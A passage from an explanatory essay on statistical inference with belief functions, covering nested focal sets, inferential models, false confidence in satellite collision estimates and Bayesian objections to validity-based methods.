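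The likelihood method differs in having nested focal sets. The plausibility of "A or B" is therefore the larger of the two plausibilities, so combining hypotheses that fit badly never produces one that fits well. A hypothesis has positive Bel only if it includes the best-fitting value, and its Bel is high only if every value outside it fits poorly. Raner argues that nested focal sets are nearly required if the values with Pl above 0.05 are to form a 95 per cent confidence region in every problem.

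Martin and Liu call a method that turns data into degrees of belief an "inferential model". Their original version changes one step of Dempster's construction to get nested sets. The balance's reading is the weight plus an error. Dempster would subtract a randomly drawn error from the reading, which gives back the bell curve. Martin and Liu draw an error at random and then allow every error up to that size in either direction, so each draw gives an interval centred on the reading. If the balance reads 50.5 grams, the false hypothesis that the weight is more than 0.05 grams from 50 gets a Bel of 0.35, compared with 0.96 under the bell curve. Its Bel reaches 0.95 only when the reading is off by more than about 2 grams, which happens 4.4 per cent of the time.

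### Bayesian replies

A Bayesian can answer that the satellite figures are correct. If the true distances between passing satellites are spread evenly over a wide area, as the standard calculation in effect assumes, then among 10,000 close approaches with a computed collision probability of 0.5 per cent, about 50 will end in a collision and 9,950 will not. The 99.5 per cent confidence in a miss therefore matches how often the satellites miss. Balch and colleagues look only at the 50 collisions and find that the operator was confident of a miss in all of them. They are right, but the same would hold for any rare event that the data cannot reveal in advance.

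This reply seems right, if incomplete, and it changes what counts as the operator's mistake. A 1 in 200 chance of losing a satellite may well justify a manoeuvre, so the mistake would be to treat a 99.5 per cent chance of safety as an all-clear. Probability dilution also becomes less strange, because with poor data the operator's estimate stays close to the general rate of satellite collisions, which is low.

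But the reply depends on the prior being accurate for actual orbits. Martin agrees that someone whose prior is based on real information need not worry about false confidence, and thinks they should use that prior. He objects to the default prior that people adopt because they have no information. If we calculate from the prior itself, the chance that the data will multiply the probability of any hypothesis by more than 20 is at most 5 per cent. This is reassuring when a low prior probability reflects evidence against the hypothesis. But a default prior gives a collision a low probability only because the colliding positions take up little space, and the 5 per cent limit then means that the data will seldom be able to correct that probability.

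Another Bayesian objection is that the corrected plausibility depends on data nobody observed. Suppose the doctors who treated ten patients had planned to stop at the third failure, and it came with the tenth patient. The likelihoods are the same as before, so the likelihood method still assigns a plausibility of 0.44 to a chance of 0.5, and a Bayesian's conclusions don't change either. But the corrected plausibility falls from 0.34 to 0.21, because different results could have occurred. Denœux finds little reason to count results that didn't occur when we weigh the one that did. A defender of validity has to reply that an error rate belongs to a procedure, which includes the stopping rule. That reply is awkward on the support reading, since two investigators with identical observations would report different degrees of support for the same hypothesis.

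Balch and colleagues concede that validity also fails to answer the older Bayesian criticism that a method can have excellent error rates and still give plainly unreasonable answers in particular cases. They regard validity as a necessary constraint on methods for assessing risk, not a complete theory of inference.

### Where the research stands

In his 2026 survey, Cuzzolin finds no agreed way of deriving a belief function from statistical data. He objects that the original inferential models need a hidden variable and a rule for drawing random sets of its values, neither of which anyone can observe. He also thinks the likelihood method leaves most of the theory unused, because it produces only nested focal sets, so he would class it under possibility theory. He prefers to replace the likelihood with a belief function over possible data, which requires no hidden variables and allows focal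 sets of any shape.

Newer inferential models avoid his first objection, since the correction that Raner describes starts from the ordinary likelihood and needs no hidden variable. On the second objection, Cuzzolin and Raner have different goals. Someone who wants to represent all kinds of evidence will see nested sets as a restriction, because testimony about a man and a blond hair does not produce them. Others accept that restriction to get a guaranteed error rate for every hypothesis.

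The current work is about how informative a valid method can be. Valid methods for the same problem range from nearly vacuous to very informative. Raner cites a 2025 theorem by Martin and Jonathan Williams that, under standard conditions, requiring validity does not make methods less informative in large samples. For small samples, Raner proposes scoring each method by the average size of its confidence regions, or by how far they extend from the true value. The ranking can depend on the choice of score, and even on whether we express the same unknown quantity as, say, a standard deviation or its square.
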